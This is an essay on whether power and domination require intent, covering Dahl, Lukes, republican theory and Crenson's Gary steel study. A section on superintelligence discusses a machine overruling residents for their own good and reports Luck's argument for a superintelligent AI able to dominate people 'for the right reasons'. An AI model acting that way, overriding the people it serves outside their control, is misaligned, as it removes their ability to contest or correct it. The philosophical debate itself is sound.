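# Whether power over others can arise without intent to dominate

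## Power, intent and indifference: the terms of the dispute

Power over others, in the broad sense common in political philosophy, is the ability to affect what they can do, choose or suffer. Philosophers and social scientists have long disagreed about whether the powerful party must intend such effects. Suppose a miller owns a sluice gate on a stream that forty households below the mill use to water their gardens. In dry weeks he shuts the gate to save water for his wheel, and the gardens fail. He has no wish to govern the households, gains nothing from their loss and has never asked them for anything, yet they plan their summers around his gate. Does he have power over them, and does he dominate them?

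The question of whether power requires a wish to rule other people is easily confused with the question of whether it requires any intention at all. Most of the disagreement among the classic definitions concerns the second question.

### Definitions with and without intent

Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defined power as "the production of intended effects". He treated it as a quantity, so A has more power than B if A achieves many of the effects he intends and B only a few. He conceded that this comparison fails when achievements differ in kind, as when two artists both want to paint well and get rich, but one succeeds only at painting and the other only at making money. The definition is not specific to power over other people. The miller has power in Russell's sense because he grinds flour as he intends, but that power does not include withering the beans downstream, which he did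 not intend.

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship will be in a position to "carry out his own will despite ...", whatever that probability rests on. On this account, an actor must have a will to have power, but need not want to command anyone. If the households come to the mill to protest and the miller keeps grinding, he has carried out his will against theirs, even though he only wanted to make flour.

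The sociologist Dennis Wrong later modified Russell's definition, making power the capacity of some persons to produce intended and foreseen effects on others. Because "capacity" replaces "production", a person can have power without using it. The phrase "intended and foreseen" is less clear. Read strictly, it leaves out effects that the actor foresees only as by-products. According to a piece on the opinion site OpEdNews, however, Wrong's theory counts effects that the actor foresaw without aiming at them and excludes those he did not anticipate. The piece is a weak source, but its reading makes better sense of "foreseen", which would add little if the actor had to intend every effect.

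*Power: Interpersonal, Organizational, and Global Dimensions*, a set of MIT lecture notes from 2005, uses a story about two neighbours and a hedge to argue that power requires intention. Whenever A steps into his garden, B leaves his own and goes indoors. An observer concludes that A has power over B, since A can send B inside at any time. A is surprised to hear this, because he was not wearing his glasses and did not know B was there. The notes classify A's effect on B as influence and reserve "power" for intended effects, on the grounds that without intention there would be power with no initiation and no social relation.

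The story is more persuasive about what A did than about what he can do. Once somebody tells A about the pattern, he can clear the next garden whenever he likes, even though nothing about B or the hedge has changed. A defender of the intent requirement could reply that A cannot use an ability at will until he knows he has it.

The notes direct the story against the political scientist Robert Dahl, whose formula of 1957 is still where many discussions of power begin. According to Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), A has power over B so far as A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". He contrasted a man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep to the right, as they would in any case, with a policeman who turns traffic left or right at a junction where most of it would go straight ahead. Only the policeman makes a difference, and Dahl proposed to measure it:

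M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Here w is an act by A, x is a response by B, and M stands for *Macht*, German for "power". If a professor's threat to fail a student raises the chance that the student reads a certain book over the holidays from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. If the threat changes nothing, M is zero and the professor has no power over the student's holiday reading.

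Whether this requires intent depends on which part of Dahl's article one reads. Dahl wrote that M is independent of A's intent. He gives the example of a father who asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, which invariably makes the boy go swimming. M is then negative, and Dahl was willing to call this negative power. But the father did intend something, so the example shows an effect contrary to intention, not an effect without intention. Elsewhere in the article, Dahl describes the intuitive idea as a "successful attempt" to change what B does, and an attempt implies intent. David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, finds the same implication in the formula itself, because "getting" someone to do something implies purpose in ordinary English.

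M can still be calculated when A has no purpose. If the households carry water by hand on 95 days in 100 when the gate is shut and on 5 in 100 when it is open, the miller's M is 0.90, whatever he intends. But M measures only what the households do, so it leaves out the loss to a family that watches its beans die without responding. In 1976 Dahl revised his definition so that A's preferences lead to the change in B's behaviour. Baldwin explains that this made it easier to allow for people who adjust in advance to what they expect A to want. A preference can have that effect even if A makes no attempt to influence them.

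In the second edition of *Power: A Radical View* (2005), Steven Lukes explicitly drops the requirement of intent. He observes that powerful people induce deference without meaning to, and that a decision to raise prices or to invest opens or closes choices for people the decision-maker does not know. He counts such effects as power only if the agent could have acted otherwise, the consequences were foreseeable (even if the agent did not foresee them), and they matter to somebody's interests. He sets these limits because he thinks that attributing power to someone means holding them at least partly responsible for the consequences.

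Baldwin complains that Lukes still defines power as benefiting its holder, which would exclude a miller who gains nothing from dry gardens. But Lukes's wording is looser, since he speaks of agents who further their own interests "and/or" affect the interests of others.

Without limits of this kind, the concept of power becomes very broad. In *The Fundamental Nature of Power*, the political scientist R. J. Rummel defines power as a capacity to produce both intended and unintended effects, and he includes the walker whose approach makes other pedestrians change course. This definition is consistent, but it gives everybody power over nearly everybody they meet and does little to distinguish the miller from a passer-by.

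Lukes and LaDawn Haglund, in *Power and Luck*, report an objection from the opposite side, that some people who seem powerful are only lucky, because they get what they want without trying. This description fits a miller whose only competitor's mill burns down better than it fits the owner of the sluice gate, whose actions affect what happens to the gardens.

Some of this disagreement arises because people have different reasons for talking about power. Lukes, following the philosopher Peter Morriss, distinguishes practical, moral and evaluative reasons. Someone planning a garden needs to know what the miller can do, whatever his motives. Someone apportioning blame needs to know what he meant or could have known. A critic of the village's water rules may condemn them even though nobody planned or foresaw the harm. For people who want to know whether they are exposed to another's power, the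 practical purpose comes first. For that purpose, intent is evidence of what the holder is likely to do, but he can have the power without it.

### Four states of mind

The miller could shut the same gate in different states of mind. Suppose the households have refused him a right of way, and he shuts the gate in July until they give in. He is trying to control them, and this is power under every definition so far.

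Now suppose the miller has to shut the gate to repair the wheel. He knows the gardens will go dry, so he warns the households and waits for a wet week. His aim is to repair the wheel, but he foresees the harm to the households and takes it into account. Another miller knows just as much but gives the harm no weight and does the repair on whichever day suits the carpenter. One can test for this indifference by asking whether he would have chosen another day if there had been four hundred gardens below the mill instead of forty.

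A miller newly arrived from the city does not know that anybody uses the water downstream, though he could find out by walking for ten minutes. If the stream reached the gardens through an unmapped underground channel, he could not have found out, and on Lukes's account the damage would not count as an effect of his power.

Indifference means deciding without giving any weight to the effects on others, whether or not one foresees them. It covers both the miller who goes by the carpenter's diary and the newcomer who has never looked. Russell would find power over the households only in the July closure. Dennis Wrong, on the generous reading, would add both repairs. Lukes would also add the newcomer, as would anyone who applied Dahl's measure to the households' trips with buckets. None of these definitions distinguishes the miller who waits for rain from the one who does not care. Whether a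 person cares about the people he affects bears on how he will probably use his power and how much they should blame him, but on these definitions it does not settle whether he has any.

### Having power, using it and dominating

Intentions belong most naturally to acts, and a person can have an ability without acting on it. The miller has his power even while he is asleep. Lukes calls it the exercise fallacy to identify power with the occasions on which somebody uses it. He also warns against identifying power with the resources used to exercise it, since the military superiority of the United States in Vietnam did not amount to power there. He adds that an ability to bring about intended effects may concern what the agent actually intends or what he might hypothetically intend. On the hypothetical reading, even a definition tied to intention grants power to a miller who has no designs on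 anyone, because he could dry out the gardens if he chose to. The remaining dispute is whether he exercises that power when he dries them out unintentionally.

Power to is the ability of an agent to bring about outcomes, whether or not they affect anyone else. Lukes finds the contrast between power to and power over in Spinoza's Latin, where *potentia* is the power of things to exist and act and *potestas* concerns being in the power of another. He treats power over as a special case of power to, and he uses the term more narrowly than the broad sense above, to mean securing other people's compliance by constraining their choices. The miller doesn't seek anyone's compliance, but he has power over the households in the broad sense, as a by-product of his power to grind. People can also lack the power to do something without being under anyone's control. A drought leaves the gardens as dry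 as a closed gate does, but it doesn't put the households in anyone's power.

Domination is a narrower term still. It means being subject to another's power without adequate control over it. Power is uncontrolled, or "arbitrary" in older texts, when those subject to it cannot check it, contest it or force its holder to take account of their interests. If a water court can order the gate open, and the households can afford to bring a case, the miller keeps his power over them but dominates them less or not at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018) describes theories as agreeing that domination is a kind of unconstrained and unjust social power, but disagreeing about who or what can dominate and whether domination requires the exercise of power.

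Much recent work on the subject comes from republicanism, a tradition in political thought (unrelated to the American party) that the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived. Republicans treat freedom as the absence of domination, while the liberal view, which Isaiah Berlin made famous, is that people are free so far as nobody interferes with them. The two views differ when someone could interfere but does not. An employee whose employer may dismiss her at will, but never does, suffers no interference. On the republican view she is still unfree, because she keeps her job only as long as the employer chooses. What the employer wants hardly matters to this judgment, which depends on what he could do and what would stop him, and Pettit attaches conditions to both.

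Some theories of domination take the power holder's outlook into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which domination always works through norms or rules that the dominator, the dominated or both regard as legitimate. On these theories, a miller who claims no authority over anyone may still dominate the village, because he owns the gate under rules that the village probably accepts. Whether he does depends on whether owning the gate amounts to claiming authority.

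### Four questions for any case

One can put the same four questions to the case of a slaveholder, a steel company, a computer program or a voting rule.

Asking what a holder of power can do to others produces a list of abilities, such as withholding something they need, but the question assumes that someone holds the power. Lukes accepts states, firms and other groups that can coordinate their actions as holders, but refuses to attribute power to structures or processes that are not agents. The question may therefore have no answer when harm comes from a market or a set of rules, though this does not lessen the harm.

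The holder of power may intend an effect on others, foresee it or ignore it. Organisations seldom admit which, so the warnings they received and what they did afterwards are usually better evidence than their stated aims.

What can the others do to stop it, leave or get redress? The miller's households could sell their homes and go, but each would bear an exit cost, meaning whatever a person loses by leaving a relationship in which someone else has power over them. A house with a dead garden sells for less, so the miller's power gives the households a reason to leave and also makes leaving more expensive.

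Dahl doubted that the number of people affected by power and the depth of its effect on them could be combined into one figure. He could almost certainly get each of ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought it arbitrary to say which of them had more power, because no valid method puts the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability on a single scale. Measures of concentration, which show how far power over many people lies with a few holders, do not remove this difficulty. It is just as hard to rank a miller who can ruin forty gardens against a water company that can slightly lower the pressure in a million taps.

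## The kind slaveholder and the friendly superintelligence

Suppose a man in Virginia in 1850 owns a blacksmith and leaves him alone. The blacksmith picks his own jobs, keeps his wages and lives in town with his wife. His owner has never refused him anything and has no wish to. From week to week, the blacksmith's life looks almost the same as that of the free wheelwright across the street. Republicans nevertheless hold that the blacksmith has no freedom at all, and their theory of domination rests on that judgment. In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) quote the seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney, who wrote that a man is a slave even if he serves "the best and gentlest man in the world".

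### What the owner can do

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow starts from the three conditions for domination that Philip Pettit gave in *Republicanism* (1997). One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, "on an arbitrary basis", in "certain choices that the other is in a position to make".

The blacksmith's owner meets all three. In *Domination and Subordination*, a draft for a seminar at New York University, Pettit (2026) counts removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these as interference. The owner could lock the blacksmith in a barn, fine him for working for a man the owner dislikes, or tell him falsely that a customer has cancelled. He can interfere with what Pettit calls basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as managing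 their own affairs, moving house and making contracts. The owner's power is also arbitrary in the sense Pettit gave the word in 1997, because the owner can interfere or not as he pleases, and nothing forces him to track the blacksmith's interests as the blacksmith judges them.

None of these conditions depends on what the owner wants. If the law of Virginia, the owner's money and the sheriff who brings back runaways all stay the same and only the owner's mood changes, he can quarrel with the blacksmith over a gate hinge and sell him to a trader bound for Louisiana. He needs no new power to do this. He already had it in the years before the quarrel, when the blacksmith could make his own choices only because the owner let him. If the power stays the same when the owner's wishes change, those wishes cannot be part of the power. A man who inherited the blacksmith and finds owning him tedious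 dominates him as fully as a man who enjoys giving orders.

Protection therefore has to hold even if the power holder's wishes change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the robustness requirement and describes it as perhaps the central insight of the republican revival. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit, who made the same point in 2011: open doors are not enough for freedom if a doorkeeper could close, jam or conceal one "more or less without cost". The condition about cost matters because a doorkeeper who would go to prison for shutting a door is in a different position.

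Pettit does hold, however, that interference is something an agent does knowingly and that an agent must know of its power in order to dominate. The miller newly arrived from the city, who shuts his gate unaware of the gardens below, therefore does not yet dominate the households, though on Lukes's account he already has power over them. If nothing checks him, he begins to dominate them when he learns about the gardens, whatever he feels about the news. The miller who knows about the gardens but gives them no weight also dominates the households, because he could dry out the gardens on purpose, not because beans died during his repairs. On this theory, domination requires the ability to interfere intentionally but no intent to dominate, and indifference does not add to it.

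Pettit's everyday check for domination is the "eyeball test". People pass it if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. A defiant slave fails even if he feels no fear, and a timid free man can pass even if he cringes before everybody. Sparrow reads the test more psychologically, as evidence of whether people feel dominated, and infers that such feelings are usually accurate. Pettit's version is safer, because years of kind treatment might leave the blacksmith quite at ease with a man who can sell him.

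### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

The word "arbitrary" is easy to misunderstand. In ordinary English, arbitrary power is power used without good reasons, and a benevolent owner has plenty of good reasons. If he steps in only to stop the blacksmith from drinking himself to death, he tracks the blacksmith's interests, though nothing forces him to. A reader who overlooks that nothing forces him may conclude that the owner does not dominate the blacksmith.

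By 2012, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Pettit preferred to speak of uncontrolled power. Interference is uncontrolled when the person subjected to it does not control it, even if the interferer means well. If the blacksmith asks a friend to hold back his wages until Saturday, he controls her interference, but he has no such control over an owner who does the same for the blacksmith's own good. In his 2026 draft, Pettit still uses the older word, "arbitrary", but explains it as "unchecked". He also warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference, which is a power without a check, with a power of arbitrary interference, where "arbitrary" is a judgment about the interference itself.

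Pettit's definition needs a standard for how much control is enough. Hardly any citizen meaningfully controls a modern state, and requiring only a fair share of control would bring a moral notion into a definition that he wants to keep descriptive. In his earlier work, Frank Lovett required less. He thought that power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows about them, whoever made them. He accepted the awkward result that apartheid administered strictly according to known rules might no longer count as domination, though it would still be oppressive.

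The blacksmith's prospects differ under the two views. A statute that let owners sell people only on a few fixed grounds would protect him from being sold on a whim, and on Lovett's view it would reduce the domination. But the blacksmith would have had no say in the statute and could not change it.

### The gentle giant, the carer and the bully

If the capacity to interfere with others is enough for domination, domination may be everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard cases. Matthew Kramer's gentle giant could overpower the people around him but never would. Marilyn Friedman points to persuasive people, who could talk the gullible out of their savings, and to carers, who could infect a wound they are supposed to clean. She proposes that only actual or attempted interference should count. Eva Feder Kittay similarly holds that unequal power over a dependent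 person becomes domination only when someone abuses it. Pettit has accepted this uncomfortable consequence of his view, at least for a state of nature, where he says that both caring and uncaring parents dominate their children.

Friedman's remedy excludes the case from which the theory began, because the blacksmith's owner has neither interfered nor tried to. It also implies, as Victoria Costa objects, that a woman who prevents a man's interference by flattering him or keeping out of his way is not dominated.

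A better reply starts with what it takes to have a capacity, which Ingham and Lovett set out in a simple game. Let v stand for how strongly A wants B not to do something, such as leave the house, and let c stand for how burdensome it would be for A to stop her. A intervenes if v is greater than c. He has the ability to frustrate B's choice if he would intervene provided he cared enough, and if she would give way when he did. This definition depends on what he would do if he cared enough, so how much he actually cares does not affect whether he has the ability.

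A dominates B if nothing sufficiently constrains this ability. To test whether a constraint is sufficient, Ingham and Lovett consider every possible version of A who would still intervene (those for whom v ≥ c) and ask whether people can ignore them. People can ignore them if little would change once it became common knowledge that A is not one of them. Common knowledge means that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

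Suppose A and B share a house, and A would go to prison for years if he held B captive. Only a deranged A would do it, and B already lives as if A were not deranged. A slaveholder has less to deter him. To stop a slave from doing something, he only has to get out of his chair, cross a hot lawn and speak to his foreman. The slave therefore has reason to flatter or plead with him, and she would have less reason if everybody learned that he would never bother.

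Ingham and Lovett deny that this reduces domination to the probability of interference. Under traditional family law, a wife may be certain that her husband will never use his right to keep her from taking a job. Employers are less certain, so they make less effort to recruit her, and she has less reason to train. They would all act differently if his good nature were common knowledge. He therefore dominates her no matter how sure she is that he won't use his right.

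The test gives a sensible answer about the giant. In a town with a working criminal court, he would go to prison for breaking a neighbour's arm, and his neighbours don't plan around the chance that he would do it anyway. On an island without courts, they would give him their best fish to placate him. Laws against abuse likewise make the possibility that a carer would harm a patient "ignorable", in Lovett's terms. A devoted nephew who looks after an old man behind a locked door, with no visits from nurses or neighbours, still dominates him. Saying so is not a criticism of the nephew, and regular visitors would help to remedy the domination.

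Ian Shapiro's playground bully is a harder case. He could beat up any of the smaller children, but everybody knows that he beats up only black children. Shapiro suggests that he dominates only the black children, whereas Pettit's conditions seem to cover all the children he could beat. Ingham and Lovett's test appears to support Shapiro's view. If it is already common knowledge that the bully leaves white children alone, making it common knowledge would change nothing, so by this test the white children are free of him even though only his prejudice protects them. By the same reasoning, the blacksmith would be free if his owner's kindness were common knowledge, a result no republican wants.

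The best defence is probably that preferences change. Ingham and Lovett do not assume that A's preferences are stable over time, so what everybody knows about the bully today doesn't settle what he will do next week. A white child who takes a black friend's side may become a target too. The blacksmith has reason to stay on good terms with his owner for the same reason.

The philosopher Christopher McCammon answers the charge of "cheap domination" by requiring that a dominator have the power to impose. Someone with this power can make refusing worse for another person than complying, so that one person's will can replace the other's. The slaveholder and the giant on the island have this power, but somebody who could take the last seat in a café before you does not. McCammon can therefore exclude many trivial cases without considering what the powerful want. Dorothea Gädeke narrows domination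 differently, by requiring a background of unequal social status.

### What the owner thinks of the blacksmith

Melvin Rogers and Christopher Lebron, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, object that republicans give too little weight to the character of the powerful. Rogers draws on nineteenth-century black American writers such as Martin Delany, Maria Stewart and David Walker, who wanted freedom from the arbitrary power of white Americans but also a change in the culture that valued black people less. Laws can restrain an owner without changing his opinion of the people he owned. Lebron argues that dominators come to believe myths that justify their position, such as that they hold it by merit.

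This objection has force in the case of the kind owner. He may be generous to the blacksmith and still think him a lesser sort of man, and the blacksmith would have a complaint against that opinion even if a court prevented his sale. But this complaint is in addition to the one about the owner's power, because an owner who came to regard the blacksmith as his equal could still sell him if he kept the deed. The attitude Rogers and Lebron describe is close to indifference, since people who think others are worth less tend to give their interests less weight. It may explain why a system of domination lasts so long and why freeing people does not end the harm.

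In a 2023 book, Niko Kolodny goes further and argues that inferiority is a better name for what is wrong with slavery. Pettit wrote his 2026 draft as a reply, so he summarizes Kolodny as an opponent. Kolodny calls republicans "possibilists" because they seem to complain about what someone does in an imaginary world. He adds that, on their view, no one could escape domination, since other people might always band together against you.

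Pettit answers by distinguishing what an agent can do from what might merely happen. The blacksmith's owner can sell him tomorrow. The wheelwright might lose his shop and end up at the mercy of an employer, but nobody has that power over him yet, so he should worry in proportion to how likely this is. The blacksmith has a further complaint, which holds however unlikely a sale is, because his owner already has the power to sell him. Strangers who have not banded together, and do not know that they could, also have no such power yet.

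This answer seems sound on possibility. The comparison with inferiority is less clear-cut, because Kolodny may be right that being ranked below someone is an evil in itself. But the kind owner is an awkward case for his account. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks that greater power subordinates someone only if the stronger party uses or endorses it, or the weaker party submits to it. If an owner did neither and his blacksmith refused to submit, the owner would apparently not subordinate the blacksmith, even though he could still sell him. Kolodny also confines subordination to relations between natural persons, whereas Pettit allows any agent to dominate, including a state or a company.

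### Minsky's pets

Sparrow extends the argument to machines. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if computers ever took control, people would survive at their sufferance, and that with luck "they might decide to keep us as pets". Some people who worry about superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human in almost every field, want to build a "friendly" AI that would keep taking human interests into account. Sparrow replies that a friendly superintelligence would be in the same position as the kind slaveholder. It could interfere in human choices whenever it liked, and people would be safe only because it chose not to.

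A more considerate machine might ask people what they want and then carry it out, as an executive serves a legislature. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", which requires more than listening. A government has to justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who reject the justification must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Sparrow adopts the assumption, generally shared by writers on superintelligence, that such a machine could defeat any human attempt to limit it. His argument would not show that the machine dominates people who could reliably switch it off. If they could not, McCammon's narrower definition of domination would not exempt the machine, because it could defeat all resistance and so would have the power to impose.

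Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that people can contest an act of interference only if they can tell when it is arbitrary, which requires rulers and ruled to have roughly comparable cognitive abilities. An off switch is of limited use to people who cannot tell when to press it. Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate people who had no effective means of contesting its decisions. Where the gap in ability is permanent, Rost holds that this problem calls for new normative theory rather than better-designed institutions.

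### A motive that cannot change

The hardest case for Sparrow is a machine that could never want to harm anyone. He says this case pushes republican intuitions "to their limits", and he gives two answers to it. He first says the machine could still "eat" us if it wanted to, so we would remain subject to its whims. He then says human freedom would require a machine that could not act against human interests, presumably because its design prevents it from ever wanting to. The two answers are compatible only if never wanting something differs from being unable to want it. For example, an owner who stays kind until he dies never wants to sell the blacksmith, but he could have come to want it.

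Sparrow doubts that a being with such hardwired limits would be an agent. In *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, Luck (2024) points out that his own readers are presumably incapable of genuinely wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Pettit's definition of an agent supports Luck. It requires a system to achieve its goals reliably as circumstances vary, guided by its picture of those circumstances, but it does not require that the system could have had other goals.

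Does such a motive check the machine's power, or does it only show that the machine is a reliable master? In Ingham and Lovett's game, the law protects B by raising c, the cost of intervening, while kindness protects her by keeping v low. Either way, A stays out of her affairs. Republicans trust the law and distrust kindness because v can rise whenever A changes his mind. If the machine's design permanently caps v, they lose that reason for distrust and can no longer reply, as they could about the bully, that next week may be different.

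According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit allowed in 2012 that an inner force could reduce domination, but only if it disables the agent as a deep-seated neurosis might. A slaveholder's paralysing horror of giving orders would meet that standard, but mere good nature would not. A machine that could not form the wish to harm people seems to meet it too. On Lovett's earlier view, the case for the machine might be even stronger, since a fixed goal that everybody knew about could itself count as a constraint.

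A machine that cannot want to harm people can still overrule them. Suppose its fixed motive is to do what is good for people, and it decides to move a town off a flood plain against the residents' wishes. It may be right about the flood risk, but the residents cannot make it stop. Pettit wrote in 1997 that interference is non-arbitrary only if those affected can more or less effectively contest it. The machine is therefore still the residents' master, even though it reliably acts for their good. A machine whose fixed motive was to stop whenever the residents objected would come much closer to being under their control, because their objection, rather than its opinion of their interests, would decide what it did.

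Somebody also has to choose the machine's motive. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that when an AI's built-in values coerce people, the primary coercer is the person or organisation that defined those values, and the AI is only the means. If a company can rewrite the motive, the residents have the blacksmith's problem again, with the company as owner. Making the motive impossible to rewrite would protect them from a later change in it, but would also leave them stuck with any mistake in the design. Sparrow also warns that locking in a machine's motives raises the risk that its idea of human interests will drift apart from people's own.

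In his main reply, Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but disputes that this must be bad. He applies Sparrow's reasoning to an all-powerful, perfectly good God. Nobody could overthrow such a God or meet him as an equal, so anyone who accepts the argument should apparently hope that God does not exist. Luck would rather give up the premise that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a decadent humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation capable of rivalling it. A machine that cannot act against human interests lets this happen, while one that can act against them intervenes. Luck prefers the future with intervention, and concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", with somebody able to dominate them for the right reasons.

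The story shows that somebody should be able to stop the attack, but not that this power must be uncontrolled. A republican could give it to a court or an alliance that people can contest. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that bringing up children without any domination would deprive them of the intimacy and care they need. But she asks parents to dominate as little as they can, and Luck accepts that adults lack the vulnerabilities that may justify such power over children. He is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

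## U.S. Steel and the air of Gary, Indiana

A slaveholder can have power for years without using it. The political scientist Matthew Crenson made the more surprising argument that U.S. Steel delayed pollution control in Gary, Indiana, for years while saying and doing very little.

### Two steel cities

Crenson wanted to know why some American cities took up air pollution as a political issue much later than others. His book *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) includes part of his 1969 University of Chicago dissertation, *Non-issues in city politics*. Steven Lukes, who describes the study at length in *Power* (first published in 1974), says Crenson began by showing that neither the level of pollution nor the make-up of the population could fully explain the differences between cities. He then compared Gary with neighbouring East Chicago, which was just as polluted and had a similar population.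 East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962.

U.S. Steel had built Gary, and the city owed its prosperity to the company. Gary also had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies, and it had no strong party organisation when it passed its ordinance.

On Crenson's account, nobody in Gary raised the issue for a long time because people expected U.S. Steel to object. When activists did raise it, they made no progress for several years. The threat of state or federal action eventually did much to force the issue into the open, but the company still influenced the ordinance's content. One activist, who wished there had been a fight, recalled that executives would agree that air pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", and then do nothing either way.

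Lukes writes that the company did all this without acting or entering the political arena. His claim is slightly stronger than Crenson's, which he quotes, that the company "seldom intervened directly". The difference matters because a few private words to the right councilman could have produced some of the effect that Crenson credits to reputation.

Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to test what he had found in these two. Air pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power, and the issue also did worse where industry kept silent about it. Strong parties usually held it back too, because party machines trade in specific favours, which clean air does not provide. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because the party wanted to bargain for industry's influence.

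Gary had both a strong party and a powerful company. If it followed the wider pattern, its party should have brought pollution controls sooner, which makes U.S. Steel a better explanation for the delay. But the comparison covers only two cities, and interviews about reputation record what leaders believed industry could do, which may differ from what it could actually do.

### Keeping an issue off the agenda

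Robert Dahl defined power as getting someone to do what he would not otherwise do. He had studied it in New Haven, Connecticut, by recording whose proposals succeeded and whose failed in decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Different people won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city, a view political scientists call pluralism. A researcher who used Dahl's method in Gary in 1955 would have found no decision on air pollution to record, and so no sign that U.S. Steel had power over the issue.

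Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz thought this method missed half the subject. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they complained that case studies of local politics had piled up without a general theory to compare them, partly because of confusion about what power is. They argued that people also exercise power when they confine politics to issues that do not threaten them. They defined a "nondecision" as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's interests. It can stifle a demand before anyone voices it, keep it from reaching the council, or defeat it when officials come to carry it out.

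Bachrach and Baratz accepted that people may put up these barriers without realising it, since merely supporting the status quo can protect those who benefit from it. But they insisted that a researcher must find some grievance, even a private one. If there is none, they said, the researcher has to presume that everyone agrees.

Lukes objects that power may be most effective when it stops people from forming a grievance. He calls Dahl's approach the one-dimensional view of power and Bachrach and Baratz's the two-dimensional view. His own three-dimensional view adds the power to shape what people want or think possible, for example through schools or control of information. People subject to such power may not complain, even though it works against their "real interests". To keep this idea from being used to justify tyranny, Lukes holds that only the people themselves can identify their real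 interests, through the choices they make when relatively free of that power.

Lukes places Crenson's study on the border between the two-dimensional and three-dimensional views of power. Gary had activists with an open grievance, but Crenson also thought that local institutions could keep vague discontent from turning into a demand, and so prevent a minority opinion from becoming a majority one.

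### What the city would otherwise have done

Claiming that A exercised power over B implies that B would have thought or acted differently without A. If A and B fight openly and A wins, the fight shows what B wanted. Lukes says in *Power* that if there was no fight, the researcher must find other grounds for believing that B would have acted differently, and must also explain how A prevented it.

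Lukes thinks that Crenson does both. People would rather not be poisoned, even if they never say so, and similar people in East Chicago chose pollution control when Gary did not. The company's reputation kept Gary from making that choice. But Lukes adds the condition that pollution control must not have meant unemployment. That is a lot to assume in a city that depended on one employer, where some residents may have preferred smoke and wages to clean air and no job.

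Even that preference would not show that the company lacked power. If its managers would have responded to an ordinance by moving production to a town with laxer rules, the residents were yielding to something the company could choose to do. But if no owner could have fitted the filters and kept the mill open, the constraint came from the steel market, and Lukes would not count that as power.

Lukes argues that a failure to act has consequences if the action was possible and would have changed the result. U.S. Steel could have announced that it would accept controls. If such an announcement would have put the issue before the council, the company's silence helped keep it off the agenda.

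Its managers may not have understood this. Lukes distinguishes people who do not know their real motive, people who do not know how others interpret their actions, and people who do not know the consequences of their actions. He sees a special difficulty only in the third case, where he requires that the person could have foreseen the consequences. A drug company that unknowingly sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers if it could have discovered the danger. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

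U.S. Steel's executives knew that the air was bad, since they told the activists so. They may not have known that city officials took their silence as a warning, but they could have found out by asking the mayor. On Lukes's view, the company therefore exercised power whether it stayed silent out of strategy or indifference.

Few cases allow a comparison as close as the one between Gary and neighboring East Chicago. Lukes suggests that researchers can also look at what people do when the power over them weakens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when they see a way out. India's Untouchables, for instance, converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which offered hope of escape from caste discrimination. He accepts that such evidence is never conclusive.

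In the 2005 edition, Lukes withdrew his earlier definition, that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. He said it was a mistake because it committed the exercise fallacy and overlooked that powerful people can also serve the interests of others. The definition covered only one kind of power, which he now called "power as domination". *Lukes on power* (2010) also notes this change. Domination in this sense works against the interests of the people subject to it, a condition that republicans do not require. Lukes also admitted that he had treated each person as having a single set of interests, whereas a steelworker in Gary, for example, had an interest in protecting his lungs and another in keeping his job.

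He kept U.S. Steel as an example, however, and made a stronger claim than before. He argued that a company that gets what it wants without acting is all the more powerful, because using its power takes almost no effort. He added that people sometimes hold back out of fear because they have misjudged how the powerful party would react.

### A non-event as evidence

The pluralist Nelson Polsby had raised an objection in 1963 that applies to Crenson's whole approach. For every event there are infinitely many others that did not happen. Gary also did not build an opera house or ban Sunday baseball, so a researcher needs a reason to single out the missing pollution ordinance. Polsby thought it reasonable to study outcomes that a significant number of local people wanted and did not get. He thought it wholly unsatisfactory for an outsider to choose a non-event that residents did not care about,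 because the choice would probably prejudice the findings.

Raymond Wolfinger (1971) took the point further. When people don't behave as a researcher's theory says they would if left to themselves, either somebody's power stopped them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way of telling which. He also argued that research on nondecisions rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life and needs data that are hard or impossible to get, and that even the obtainable data would not support sensible conclusions about who has power. He wrote that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on the topic. Crenson's book, subtitled *A Study of Non-Decisionmaking in the Cities*, came out the same year.

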